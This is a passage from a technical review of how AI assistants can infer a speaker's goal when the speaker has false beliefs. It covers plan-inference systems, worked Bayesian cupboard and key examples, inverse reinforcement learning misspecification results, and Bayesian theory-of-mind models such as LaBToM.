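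Kronfeld also proposes a way for a program to represent such errors. The program groups all the descriptions that a person believes apply to the same object, whether or not they do. Oedipus, for example, has one group of descriptions for his mother and another for his wife, although they are the same woman. The speaker who wants the purple key makes the opposite mistake if there is a blue key next door, because they have put "the key on the table" and "the blue key" in one group although the descriptions apply to two different keys.

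### Finding the right object anyway

In the water-pump recordings, listeners often found the right part even when the speaker's description fitted nothing. The programs of the time failed if there was no exact match. Goodman's program, FWIM ("Find What I Mean"), looks for objects that match part of the description, then relaxes the description until one of them fits. It tends to drop adjectives first, then prepositional phrases, then relative clauses, because speakers tend to put the more important information last. Other rules take into account how specific a feature is and how well a listener can perceive it. If someone asks for "the blue block" and there isn't one, most people will assume they want the turquoise block, and FWIM imitates this.

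According to Goodman, picking the closest match isn't enough, because objects have many features and the context affects which ones the program should ignore. But FWIM relaxes a description only when nothing matches it literally, so it would fetch the key that really is blue from the next room unless it first restricted the search to objects that the two people were already attending to, as Barbara Grosz proposed in the 1970s.

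*Collaborating on Referring Expressions* (Heeman and Hirst, 1995) treats a description as a small plan for getting the listener to identify something. Each part of the plan has conditions. If one fails, the listener marks that part as an error, and the two work out a better description together. In the purple-key example, the listener might ask, "The purple one?" and the speaker might say yes. The model can locate the fault in the word "blue", but it doesn't use the error to revise the listener's beliefs, such as those about how the speaker sees colours.

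One possible condition is that the two people mutually believe that the object has the property in question, meaning that each believes it, each believes that the other does, and so on. Heeman and Hirst cite several sources for this condition, including Perrault and Cohen's *It's for your own good* (1981), a note on inaccurate reference that deals with the speaker's and hearer's individual and mutual beliefs.

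What the speaker and listener believe can matter more than whether a description is true. In an example from *Definite reference and mutual knowledge*, Ann refers to the film showing at the Roxy tonight, which she knows is *Monkey Business*. Bob is likely to think of *A Day at the Races*, so her accurate description would lead him to the wrong film. A false description can also work. A family may still ask for "the biscuit tin" years after they started keeping sewing things in it. None of them is mistaken about what the tin holds, and they would soon get annoyed if an assistant corrected them.

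### Plans that rest on false beliefs

Finding the right object doesn't help if the speaker's plan for it won't work. CLIPS assumes that the plan suits the world as it is, and programs of the early 1980s that inferred plans from people's questions made much the same assumption. In *A Model of Plan Inference That Distinguishes Between the Beliefs of Actors*, Pollack (1986) objected that these programs used a single set of beliefs about what actions do for both the person asking and the system answering. If the person's plan was faulty, the program might fail to recognise the plan, and had no principled way to explain what was wrong with it.

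In Pollack's model, a plan is a state of mind. A person who has a plan intends to take certain actions to reach a goal, and believes that they can take each action and that the actions together will achieve the goal. These beliefs may be false. The system looks for differences between its own beliefs and those it attributes to the person.

In the main example, someone on a shared computer wants to stop Tom from reading their mail file, and asks how to set it so that only the faculty can read it. The system believes the following rule:

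Restricting a file to a group keeps person Z out unless Z is in the group or is the system manager.

Tom is the system manager, so the plan will fail. If the user knows the rule but not Tom's job, the system should tell them that Tom is the system manager. If they know his job but believe a simpler rule without the last condition, the system should tell them that file permissions don't apply to the system manager. If they are missing both facts, the system should supply both.

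The same analysis separates two rows of the table. A speaker who looks for tea in the left cupboard has a correct rule, that opening a cupboard gives access to what is inside, but is wrong about whether the tea is there. A speaker who asks for a red key at a blue door has left out the condition that the colours must match. Pollack's system can construct this second kind of error by deleting a condition from one of its own rules. A request can also be impossible because the computer has no faculty-only setting. Pollack suggests telling the user this and recommending that they move the file to a password-protected directory, which still serves the goal.

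Sometimes the system can't find a belief that would explain the plan behind a question. If it assumes the user knows that Tom is on the faculty, it can't explain why they would expect a faculty-only setting to keep him out. Pollack calls such a question incoherent. Her other example is someone who wants to talk to Kathy and therefore asks how to stand on their head. "Huh?" is often a reasonable reply, because the listener doesn't know what the mistake is and so can't correct it.

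Pollack's demonstration system, SPIRIT, handled only a few examples about computer mail and assumed its own beliefs were complete and correct. Pollack's model also covers only plans in which doing one thing amounts to doing the next, as typing a command amounts to deleting a message. It does not cover the plan with two red doors, because unlocking the first door only makes the next step possible.

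The model also does not estimate how likely each false belief is when several would explain the same question. In a later paper, *Ascribing Plans to Agents*, Konolige and Pollack had a program give explicit reasons for preferring one explanation to another, still without assuming that the person's plan was correct.

### Mistaken, lying or joking?

Suppose a speaker says, "The tea is in the left cupboard," and the assistant knows that it isn't. The statement could be an honest mistake, a lie or a joke. The assistant can tell an honest mistake from the other two if it keeps track of who believes what.

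If the assistant has reason to think the speaker believes the tea is in the left-hand cupboard, perhaps because someone moved it while the speaker was out, it should treat the mistake as honest. But if the assistant saw the speaker put the tea in the right-hand cupboard a minute ago, it has evidence that the speaker knows where the tea is. It should then infer that the speaker wants it to believe the tea is on the left, but not that the speaker believes this too.

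Recognising a joke takes more layers of belief. A liar must expect the lie to work. If the speaker knows that the assistant watched them put the tea away, they can't expect to fool it, and they aren't mistaken either, so they probably mean something other than what they said, such as the opposite. To infer this, the assistant has to believe that the speaker believes that the assistant believes that the speaker knows the tea isn't there.

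The assistant usually knows where the tea is but has no separate evidence of what the speaker believes, so it can't tell whether a speaker who names the wrong cupboard is mistaken or lying. Even with that evidence, a speaker who knows where the tea is and says "left" by accident would look just like a liar. Considering the speaker's motives can help, because someone who wants the assistant to bring them tea has nothing to gain from sending it to the wrong cupboard.

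### When the goal survives the mistake

Whether an assistant can recover the goal depends partly on the kind of mistake, but often more on what else the speaker says and does. Each of the five can leave the goal fairly clear or hide it:

| Mistake | Goal recoverable | Goal hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong description | "The blue key", when the only key around is purple | "The blue key", when there is also a real blue key |
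| Wrong belief about a location | "Get the tea from the left cupboard" | "Open the left cupboard" |
| Wrong belief about an effect | "Bring me the red key for this blue door" | "Bring me the red key", from across the room |
| Plan that cannot work | "Unlock the red door so I can get the yellow gem" | "Unlock the red door", when several gems lie that way |
| Slip of the tongue | "Open the left cupboard", while pointing to the right one | "Coffee, please", from someone who meant tea |

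Suppose someone who wants tea says, "Open the left cupboard," but has mixed up the cupboards, and the left one holds coffee. The assistant can't tell from the wording that the person wants tea rather than coffee. It would need other information, such as that this person never drinks coffee or that somebody rearranged the cupboards yesterday.

Watching the speaker helps more with slips than with false beliefs. After a slip, only the words are wrong, so the speaker still looks at the right cupboard and walks towards it. A speaker who wrongly believes that the tea is on the left will look, point and walk left, and every movement will seem to confirm the wrong goal. Plans that fail only late are easier to interpret because the early steps lead towards the goal, as they did for the stuck player in the SIPS example.

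An assistant may be able to infer the goal even when the object doesn't exist. Donnellan imagines seeing a man with a walking stick in the distance and asking whether he is the professor of history. If the man is actually carrying an umbrella, the question is still about him. If the "man" is a rock, the speaker has referred to something, but a rock can't be a professor. If it was a trick of the light, the speaker may have referred to nothing. Someone who asks for "the key on the far wall" might likewise have seen a different key, a hook or a shadow. Even if it was only a shadow, the assistant can infer that they want to get through a door.

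Pollack's incoherent question is similar in this respect. The person who asks how to stand on their head has said outright that they want to talk to Kathy, so a listener who doesn't understand why they would need a headstand can still offer Kathy's phone number.

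## What goes wrong when the assistant assumes the speaker sees the world correctly?

In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who walks to a café that has already closed. An observer who assumes the walker knew it was closed has to find another reason for the trip, such as exercise. An assistant faces the same problem when a speaker wants tea but has mixed up the cupboards.

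To infer a goal, the assistant needs the probability that a speaker with that goal would say these words. People speak from what they believe, so this probability is a sum over the beliefs the speaker might have:

P(words | goal, world) = Σ P(words | goal, belief) × P(belief | world)

The true-belief assumption gives the belief that matches the world a probability of 1 and all others 0, which leaves a single term in the sum over possible beliefs. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) makes this step explicit by defining separate variables for the state of the world and the agent's belief, then setting them equal.

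CLIPS leaves out beliefs and computes plans from the real state of the world, so a speaker's false belief distorts its predictions of both their movements and their words. The mushroom guide in the study by Sumers and colleagues and the customer in FlightPref also know what their options are and what each is like. None of these studies set out to test a misinformed speaker, so most of the failures have to be worked out from the equations, using invented numbers.

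### Coffee, tea and a teapot

The assistant knows that the coffee is in the left cupboard and the tea is in the right. It considers the speaker equally likely to want either. 95% of the time, speakers name the cupboard they believe holds what they want, and 5% of the time they name the other one by a slip. This speaker says, "Open the left cupboard."

With the true-belief assumption, a speaker who wants coffee says this with a probability of 0.95 and one who wants tea with a probability of 0.05. The assistant therefore gives coffee a probability of 0.95. Now suppose it allows a 10% chance that the speaker has the cupboards swapped in their mind:

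P("left" | coffee) = 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86

P("left" | tea) = 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.14

This "swap model" gives coffee a probability of 0.86. The difference hardly matters so far, because either assistant would open the left cupboard and expect to help with coffee.

Then the assistant notices that the speaker has taken out a teapot. Suppose people do this 80% of the time when they want tea and 10% of the time when they want coffee. The swap model now has four explanations to compare:

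| Explanation | Prior | Says "left" | Takes out teapot | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants coffee, knows the cupboards | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.1 | 43.2% |
| Wants coffee, has them swapped | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.3% |
| Wants tea, knows the cupboards | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 18.2% |
| Wants tea, has them swapped | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.8 | 38.4% |

Tea is now more likely than coffee, at 0.57, and the probability that the speaker has the cupboards swapped has risen from 0.10 to 0.39. The true-belief model includes only the two rows in which the speaker knows what is in each cupboard. It still gives coffee a probability of 0.70, which makes the teapot an odd choice by a coffee drinker.

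The chance of a swap stayed at 10% until the teapot appeared. As long as both goals are equally likely, a speaker with swapped beliefs is just as likely to say "left" as one with correct beliefs, so the word alone isn't evidence of a swap. An assistant finds out about a false belief only when the words conflict with something else it knows about the goal.

The result also doesn't depend on a high rate of confusion. With this teapot as evidence, tea becomes more likely than coffee once the prior chance of a swap exceeds about 7%. But if the assistant sets that chance to exactly zero, no evidence can raise it, because Bayes' rule multiplies by the prior.

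If there is a 50% chance that the cupboards are swapped, someone who wants coffee and someone who wants tea are equally likely to say "left", so the instruction gives no evidence about the goal. Above 50%, asking for the left cupboard becomes evidence that the speaker wants tea.

### Why asking again doesn't help

Suppose the assistant hesitates and the speaker repeats the request. If each repetition is a fresh chance for a slip, but the speaker's belief stays the same, the probability of coffee changes as follows:

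| Requests for the left cupboard, with the teapot out | True-belief model | Swap model |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Two | 0.98 | 0.52 |
| Three | 0.999 | 0.53 |

Repetition is good evidence against a slip of the tongue, so the probability of coffee rises a little in the swap model. Further repetition doesn't change that probability, because someone with a false belief will repeat the request as readily as someone with a true one. The true-belief model doesn't allow for false beliefs, so repetition brings its probability for the wrong goal close to 1.

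CLIPS would behave like the true-belief model here, because it treats every new instruction as separate evidence and multiplies in its probability. By the third request, the probability of tea would also have fallen below the 2% threshold at which the program drops a hypothesis when choosing how to help. Pointing or walking to the left would have the same effect as another request.

Real speakers may also become more insistent when their plan fails. *BASIS* (2026), a test of how well AI systems handle users with hidden beliefs, instructs the language model playing the user to hold on to one false belief and to respond to failure by trying harder in the same direction. This is a design choice, not a finding about people, though the behaviour is familiar.

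Evidence about the goal is more useful when it doesn't depend on the belief that may be mistaken. Taking out the teapot is evidence of this kind, because a person who wants tea will do it no matter where they think the tea is. So is a remark such as "I'm dying for a cup of tea".

The assistant can also look for evidence about the speaker's belief. If it knows that somebody rearranged the cupboards while the speaker was away, it might put the chance of a swap at 90%. After a single request for the left cupboard, the probability that the speaker wants tea is then 86%, even without the teapot as evidence.

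### When a mistaken speaker looks careless

When the goal is already clear and the speaker's behaviour doesn't fit it, CLIPS can only explain the mismatch as carelessness, which it represents with a low β.

Suppose the speaker has said that they want tea and then walks four steps towards the left cupboard. At each step they could have gone right instead, and each step left makes the route to the tea two steps longer, because they have to come back. At β = 2, the Boltzmann formula gives a step left a probability of 1.8%, and four in a row a probability of about one in ten million. At β = 1/8, the lowest value CLIPS considers, those probabilities are 44% and 3.7%. Four steps left are therefore about 350,000 times as likely from a careless speaker (β = 1/8) as from a reliable one (β = 2).

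This speaker walked straight to where they thought the tea was, so they were not careless. A step towards one of two places favours that place by 55 to 1 when the speaker is reliable, but by only 1.3 to 1 at β = 1/8. After misreading the speaker as careless, the assistant therefore learns little from their later movements, which are in fact very informative.

Steinhardt and Evans ran a simulation with a similar outcome, although the person in it was a procrastinator and had no false beliefs. She had nine days to finish a tedious task she cared about, and left it until the last possible day. After six days, a model that assumed noisy but otherwise optimal choices assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the task. When she finished it, the model attributed the whole sequence to a high level of noise, and its estimate of how much she cared returned to roughly its starting value.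 A model that allowed for procrastination never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

### A request that fits no plan

In the kitchen example, the mistaken request still fits some plan. But a speaker can also ask for an object that no sensible plan would use. Suppose a map has gem A behind a blue door and gem B behind a green door. The speaker wants gem A, wrongly thinks any key opens any door, and asks, "Can you pass me the red key?"

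To save time, the planner that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use for the gem puzzle ignores actions irrelevant to a goal, such as picking up unneeded keys. The plan for gem A therefore yields a command to pass the blue key, and the plan for gem B yields a command to pass the green one. Neither plan yields a command to pass the red key, so the language model has to score the speaker's request for the red key as a translation of a command to pass the blue or green one.

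Suppose the sentence has a probability of 0.00001 as a translation of "pass the blue key" and 0.00002 as a translation of "pass the green key". Both are very low, but CLIPS rescales its weights to add up to one, so gem B ends up with a probability of 67%. The factor of two reflects how the language model happens to associate colour words, and another model or different examples in the prompt might reverse it.

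The small numbers suggest that something is wrong, but CLIPS doesn't use them as a warning. Flagging every improbable sentence wouldn't work, because a long or unusually phrased request also scores low under every plan. CLIPS could distinguish a mistaken request from an oddly phrased one by comparing the sentence's best score under any plan with its score under the command it literally expresses. An oddly phrased request would score low on both, but "Can you pass me the red key?" might score 0.05 as a translation of "pass the red key", 2,500 times its score under either plan.

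### The mushroom behind the log

In reward design, a speaker's false belief can distort what the assistant learns about the speaker's preferences. Suppose a patch contains a spotted red mushroom and a spotted green one behind a log. The guide doesn't see the green one and says, "Take the spotted red one." A tourist who assumes the guide saw both will conclude that the guide rejected the green one.

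For simplicity, suppose the guide could recommend only the red or the green mushroom, and the tourist thinks green is equally likely to be two points better or two points worse than red. With β = 3, a guide who saw both and knew green was better would recommend red about once in 400 times, so the tourist becomes more than 99% sure that green is worse. Green is actually the best colour, but the tourist will now avoid it in every later patch. If the tourist had known what the guide could see, they would still have put the probability that green is better at 50% after hearing the advice.

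Researchers call this a misspecified choice set because the observer is wrong about which options the person was choosing between. In 2020, Freedman, Shah and Dragan studied it for reward learning in general and found that it is catastrophic in some cases.

### How small an error is enough?

A nearly correct model of the speaker does not guarantee nearly correct conclusions, as Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. Inverse reinforcement learning is the inference of a reward function from behaviour. They measure the distance between the true reward function and the inferred one on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the two rank every way of behaving in the same order and 0.5 means that they are nearly unrelated.

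Their theorem concerns beliefs about what actions do. If the beliefs the observer assumes differ at all from those the person acts on, no guarantee of a distance below 0.5 is possible. This holds for both perfectly optimal and Boltzmann-rational people.

A small error in a person's beliefs can badly mislead an observer who assumes those beliefs are correct. Suppose a cupboard holds coffee half the time and tea half the time, and a person values coffee at +100 and tea at −100. Opening it is worth nothing to them on average. But they think the chance of coffee is 51%, so they expect to gain 2 points and open it. An observer who assumes the person knows the true odds might conclude that they mildly like whatever is inside, and would miss that they love coffee and hate tea.

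By contrast, a wrong value of β does no harm in this theory once an observer has seen enough behaviour to know how likely the person is to take each action in each situation. The observer will still rank everything correctly. So CLIPS can adjust for an error that is harmless in the long run, but not for one that can be very harmful. But with only a few observations, as in most conversations, a wrong β makes the assistant too sure or not sure enough.

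The theorem is about the worst case, though. It relies on pairs of reward functions that look the same under one set of beliefs and very different under another. Skalse and Abate point out that restricting the possible reward functions might exclude such pairs, and an assistant choosing among four gems has already restricted them a great deal. The theorem therefore rules out a general guarantee, but it doesn't show that such an assistant will usually fail. It also doesn't apply to requests like the one for the red key, because it covers only behaviour that the observer's model considers possible.

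### A different belief for every goal

An assistant could avoid these errors by inferring the speaker's beliefs as well as their goal. This is difficult because different combinations of beliefs and goals can explain the same instruction, as in the cupboard example.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, illustrate this trade-off in a small simulated town. Someone takes a roundabout route to a vegetarian café on a day when the noodle shop is closed. They may have been avoiding the temptation of a doughnut shop on the direct route, or they may have wanted noodles and not known about the closure. If they firmly believed the noodle shop was open, the route makes most sense if they like noodles a lot. If they knew it was closed, the route is no evidence of whether they like noodles. An observer can't work out what the person prefers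 without also working out what they believed, and a few actions often aren't enough to show either. The researchers also asked people to explain such routes and got a range of explanations.

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, show that ignoring a user's false beliefs causes errors and that inferring those beliefs is difficult. They simulated a user in a grid world who was badly wrong about what the controls did but otherwise acted almost optimally. A standard method that assumed correct beliefs failed to learn what the user wanted. The same method learned the user's rewards accurately once it had an estimate of what the user thought the controls did.

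To get that estimate, the researchers first had to watch the user perform tasks with known goals. With just one such task, a belief that every action leads straight to the goal could explain everything the user did. Several tasks with different goals ruled this out. Assuming that the user's beliefs were close to reality also helped, provided that they were. Inferring the rewards and the beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first.

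In a kitchen, the assistant could do the equivalent by noticing where the speaker goes on mornings when they have said they are making tea. It could then use what it learned when the speaker says only "Open the left cupboard."

Reddy and colleagues also tested 12 people on Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to the ground with small engines. Players acted as though gravity were weaker than it is, and often crashed. The program estimated how each player expected the craft to move, then chose the control that would best produce that movement. With this help, players landed more often and crashed less. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the game had done what they intended rose from 2.75 to 5.25. The study is small, but it shows that people make errors because of a consistent false belief, which a model that treats errors as random noise would not capture.

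### When a simpler robot is safer

A pragmatic listener concludes more from the same evidence than a literal one, so it can make larger errors if its model of the speaker is wrong. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan examine this risk for a related mistake, misjudging whether a person is trying to teach.

Their literal human pursues a goal with some random noise, and their literal robot infers the goal on that assumption. Their pedagogic human chooses actions that will inform the literal robot, and their pedagogic robot assumes that the human is doing this. So even the literal robot uses a form of inverse planning rather than simply carrying out the words, but it doesn't assume that the human chose actions to inform it.

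In their example, a robot knows that people may walk on the pavement and has to learn whether they may also walk on the grass. It sees someone take the pavement, although a path across the grass would have been just as short. If walking on the grass were allowed, a literal human would have taken the pavement half the time, so a literal robot that started at even odds puts the chance that grass is forbidden at two thirds. A pedagogic human would have crossed the grass to show that it was allowed, so the pedagogic robot is certain that grass is forbidden. That certainty is unjustified if the person was just walking home.

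Milli and Dragan prove that the four possible pairs always rank in this order, although neighbouring pairs can tie:

1. Pedagogic human, pedagogic robot
2. Pedagogic human, literal robot
3. Literal human, literal robot
4. Literal human, pedagogic robot

The proof has three steps. First, the pedagogic robot is by definition the best response to a pedagogic human, so replacing it with a literal robot can't improve the result. Second, a pedagogic human does at least as well with the literal robot as a literal human does. Third, the literal robot is the best response to a literal human, so replacing it with a pedagogic robot can't improve the result. Therefore, a pedagogic human with a literal robot always does at least as well as a literal human with a pedagogic robot.

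They then used recordings from an earlier experiment in which 60 people moved through grids with three colours of tile. Each colour was either safe or carried a two-point penalty, which made eight possible reward functions. Some participants only collected points for themselves, while others knew that a learner would watch them and that the learner's points would count towards their bonus. As the theory predicts, the pedagogic robot did worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with people who were teaching.

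But the literal robot also did slightly better with the people who were trying to teach, which the theory doesn't predict, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Milli and Dragan suspected that many of these people weren't teaching as the model assumed, and found that the pedagogic model was the better description of only 70% of them. When they simulated such a mixed group, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pedagogic robot would still have been ahead at 90%, so real teachers must have departed from the model in other ways too.

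A mixture of the two models predicted the participants' behaviour far better than either alone, yet a robot that used it inferred the rewards no better. Milli and Dragan prove that a model can even get better at predicting behaviour while getting worse at inferring the hidden state that produced it. In their constructed example, the better predictor is more accurate on behaviour that only one of the two hidden states could have produced, and this extra accuracy doesn't help to tell the states apart. Someone who adds false beliefs to a model like CLIPS should therefore check that it infers goals better, not only that it predicts what people say.

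The theorem doesn't cover false beliefs directly, because all four of its characters know the facts. A simpler reason to be wary of going beyond a misinformed speaker's instruction is that extra help can make the mistake worse. A literal listener told to open the left cupboard opens the wrong cupboard and stops, and the speaker sees at once that there is no tea. An assistant that is 95% sure the speaker wants coffee may also fill the coffee machine. In the gem puzzle, where each key works only once, extra help towards the wrong gem could use up a key that the speaker needs.

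### Why assume true beliefs at all?

The strongest argument for the assumption is that it's often correct. In the kitchen example, suppose that 10% of speakers really do have the cupboards swapped, and that some ask for the right cupboard and some take out no teapot. The two models then compare as follows:

| The assistant observes | How often | True-belief model | Swap model |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Left", teapot | 10% | Coffee, 0.70 | Tea, 0.57 |
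| "Left", no teapot | 40% | Coffee, 0.99 | Coffee, 0.97 |
| "Right", teapot | 35% | Tea, 0.99 | Tea, 0.98 |
| "Right", no teapot | 15% | Tea, 0.81 | Tea, 0.58 |

The models pick different goals in only one case out of ten, and the swap model is right in only 57% of those cases. Overall, it picks the right goal 87.3% of the time, compared with 86.0% for the true-belief model. If no speaker ever confused the cupboards, the swap model would do worse, at 92% compared with 95%, because it would sometimes treat a correct instruction as a mistake.

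The larger difference is in how sure the assistant is. In the last row, the true-belief model gives tea a probability of 0.81, but tea is right only 58% of the time. This overconfidence hardly matters if the assistant is opening a cupboard, but it matters a great deal if the assistant is about to do something it can't undo.

Assuming that the speaker sees the world correctly also saves computation. CLIPS already evaluates 528 combinations of goals, costs and values of β in the gem puzzle. If the speaker might be wrong about which of two cupboards holds each of five items, they could believe in any of 32 arrangements, which would turn 528 combinations into 16,896. The planner would have to search from each arrangement, and the program would have to update the beliefs it attributes to the speaker whenever they looked inside a cupboard.

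Finally, the assumption limits how freely an assistant can explain away what it hears. If false beliefs are unrestricted, any instruction fits any goal. Someone who asks for the garden door to be opened might want tea and believe it is kept outside. An assistant that reasons this way can always find a belief that fits the instruction to the goal it already expected, and will then override correct instructions. Requiring beliefs to be true prevents this, but so does treating false beliefs as improbable unless there is some way the speaker could have come to hold them. There is hardly any in the gem puzzle, where the whole map is in view, but there are more in a kitchen, where the cupboard doors are shut and other people put things away.

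## How can an assistant infer the speaker's beliefs along with the goal?

A person's beliefs come from what they have seen and shape what they do next. An observer can therefore infer those beliefs from what the person has seen or from how they behave, and does best by using both. The Bayesian theory of mind builds on this idea by adding beliefs to inverse planning as a second hidden quantity beside the goal. ("Theory of mind" is psychologists' term for the ability to work out what others think and want.) Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011) gave an early version in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) tested the idea most fully in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, by showing people a student looking for lunch.

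Three food trucks, one Korean, one Lebanese and one Mexican, serve a campus that has only two parking spots for them. From an office door, a student can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. The student walks past the Korean truck and round the building, finds the Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. People who watch this conclude that the student wanted Mexican food most and expected to find it behind the building, although no Mexican truck appears in the scene. Someone who assumes that the student already knew which truck was behind the building can't explain the walk.

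The model reaches the same conclusion by multiplying four terms:

P(beliefs, desires, percept | action, situation) ∝ P(old belief, desires) × P(percept | situation) × P(new belief | old belief, percept) × P(action | new belief, desires)

The percept is whatever is in the student's line of sight. The third term describes how a sensible person would update their beliefs after seeing it. The last term is Boltzmann rationality again, except that the student weighs each action by what it should achieve if their beliefs were true.

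Sixteen participants rated the student's desires and initial beliefs, and the researchers compared the average ratings with those of four models in 73 scenarios:

| Model | Correlation with people (beliefs) | Correlation with people (desires) |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Assumes true beliefs | −0.02 | 0.72 |
| Assumes that walking costs nothing | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| Simple rules about movement | 0.77 | 0.62 |

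The desires column matters more for an assistant, and there the true-belief model lost accuracy but still did fairly well. The movement rules, which need no theory of mind, link walking towards a place with believing that something good is there. They matched people's belief ratings about as well as the full model did, but only after the researchers fitted ten weights to those ratings. Most of their predictions also fell into two clusters, with little variation within either.

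### A player, some boxes and a missing key

Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind*, brought the theory to the gem puzzle and added language. Their model is called LaBToM. In their version of the puzzle, a single player looks for keys that may be hidden in boxes. The player and the observer both see the maze, but neither can see into a closed box. Run forwards, the model looks like this:

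Goal: g ~ P(g)

Starting state: s₀ ~ P(s₀)

Starting belief: b₀ ~ P(b₀ | s₀)

Next state: sₜ ~ P(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

Updated belief: bₜ ~ P(bₜ | sₜ, bₜ₋₁)

Action: aₜ ~ P(aₜ | bₜ, g)

What the observer sees: oₜ ~ P(oₜ | sₜ)

In CLIPS, the speaker's actions depend on the real state of the world, whereas in this model they depend on the speaker's belief, and the state affects them only through what the speaker has seen.

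A belief in LaBToM assigns a weight to each possible arrangement of the keys. To keep the number of beliefs finite, the program divides the total weight into three equal parts, called particles, and considers every way of distributing them over the arrangements. In the kitchen, where the tea is in one cupboard and the coffee in the other, this gives four beliefs. The speaker can be certain that the tea is on the left, two-thirds sure of it, one-third sure, or certain that it is on the right.

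When the player looks into a box, the program removes from the player's modeled beliefs every arrangement that conflicts with the contents. If the player had been certain of a wrong arrangement, this would leave no arrangements, so the model must also let the player start again from those that still fit what they have seen.

To predict the next action, the program works out what each action would cost under every arrangement in the belief and averages the results:

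Q(b, a) = Σ wᵢ × Q(sᵢ, a)

Here wᵢ is the weight on arrangement sᵢ. This formula applies the Q_MDP shortcut, which CLIPS uses for the assistant's uncertainty about the goal, to a person's uncertainty about the world. The shortcut has the same weakness here, in that the modelled person will open a cupboard because the tea may be in it but sees no value in asking somebody first.

Suppose a person wants tea. Starting with the correct cupboard costs 2, and starting with the wrong one costs 5. With β at about 2.83, the value that best fitted people's judgments in the study, the four beliefs lead to these predictions:

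| Belief that the tea is on the left | Expected cost, left first | Expected cost, right first | Chance of opening the left first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | 2 | 5 | 99.98% |
| Two-thirds | 3 | 4 | 94% |
| One-third | 4 | 3 | 6% |
| None | 5 | 2 | 0.02% |

Now the person opens the left cupboard, sees coffee, shuts it and opens the right one. Someone who wanted coffee would have taken it, so the goal is almost certainly tea. The observer can also infer that the person thought the tea was more likely to be on the left, but learns very little about how sure they were. If all four beliefs were equally likely beforehand, there is now a 50% chance that the person was certain the tea was on the left, a 47% chance that they were two-thirds sure, and a 3% chance that they were one-third sure.

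### What "might" means in numbers

The language in LaBToM consists of sentences about the player, such as "The player believes that box 3 is empty." A language model translates each sentence into a formula that compares the probability the player gives a claim with a threshold. A player who "believes" a claim gives it a probability of at least 0.75. The threshold is 0.20 for "might" and "could", 0.30 for "may", 0.70 for "likely", and 0.95 for "must" and "certain". A player "knows" a claim if they believe it and it is true.

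The translator was LLaMa 3.1 8B, a small open model. It received 36 examples, and a grammar restricted its output to well-formed formulas. It translated 91% of 125 test sentences correctly or acceptably, compared with 69% without the grammar. When it had to write the threshold comparison directly instead of using words like "might" in the formula, it translated only 42% correctly or acceptably, even with a grammar for that notation.

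LaBToM then rates each sentence, starting from even odds, by whether the player's behaviour fits better with the sentence being true or false, and by how much. In the kitchen, "The person thought the tea was on the left" is true only if the person was certain, since a probability of two-thirds is below the 0.75 threshold. The chance of opening the left cupboard first is almost 1 if the sentence is true and averages 0.33 over the other three beliefs, so the sentence's rating is 0.75. "The person thought the tea might be on the left" is true for every belief except the last, and its rating is above 0.99.

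### Testing LaBToM on 20 scenarios

Ying and colleagues built 20 scenarios, including some in which the player didn't know where the keys were and some in which the player was confident and wrong. They asked 42 people to watch ten scenarios each and write sentences about what the player believed at the start and when the animation stopped. They kept 469 usable sentences. For each scenario and each of the two times, they chose three plausible sentences and added two implausible ones from other scenarios. Another 198 people then rated a selection of these at several points during each animation.

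| Method | All sentences | Current beliefs | Initial beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaBToM | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| LaBToM, player heads straight for the gem | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.07 |
| LaBToM, player has true beliefs | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4o, best prompt | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, best prompt | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.14 |

The figures are correlations with people's average ratings. The best prompt for GPT-4o contained a picture, a written account of the player's movements, and people's ratings of the other four sentences for that scenario. Even with this prompt, GPT-4o often gave high ratings to sentences that people found very unlikely.

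In one scenario, the player first walks away from box 3, and people and LaBToM both rate "The player believes that box 3 is empty" as fairly likely. When the player finds nothing in box 2 and comes back towards box 3, both ratings fall. Ratings for "The player initially believed that box 3 was empty" also fall, but less sharply, because the player may have changed their mind or may only ever have thought box 3 less promising than box 2.

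The researchers fitted the thresholds to the same ratings that they used for the test, which inflates the model's correlation a little. But when they searched nearby values for the worst thresholds instead of the best, the correlation was still 0.71. The correlation was 0.10 when the model assumed true beliefs, because that assumption can't describe people who are unsure or mistaken, and the puzzles were designed to include many of them. This result concerns beliefs, not goals, and doesn't measure how often the assumption would mislead an assistant.

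In the group's earlier paper, *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind*, the player always knew where the keys were, and a model that assumed this reached a correlation of 0.92 with people's ratings of belief sentences in 18 scenarios. The observer couldn't see into the boxes and so still had to infer the player's beliefs. The assumption did no harm because it was correct in these scenarios, and whatever the observer learned about the player's beliefs was also true of the boxes.

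People and LaBToM disagree most about knowledge. If a player walks past two boxes towards the third, LaBToM gives a probability below 50% to the statement that the player doesn't know what is in it, because the player's belief about its contents may well be true. People rate the same statement above 50%, apparently because they think that knowing what is in a box requires having looked or having some other good reason. For sentences about what the player knew at the start, the correlation between LaBToM's ratings and people's was only 0.31, even with perfect translations.

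### Do newer language models do better?

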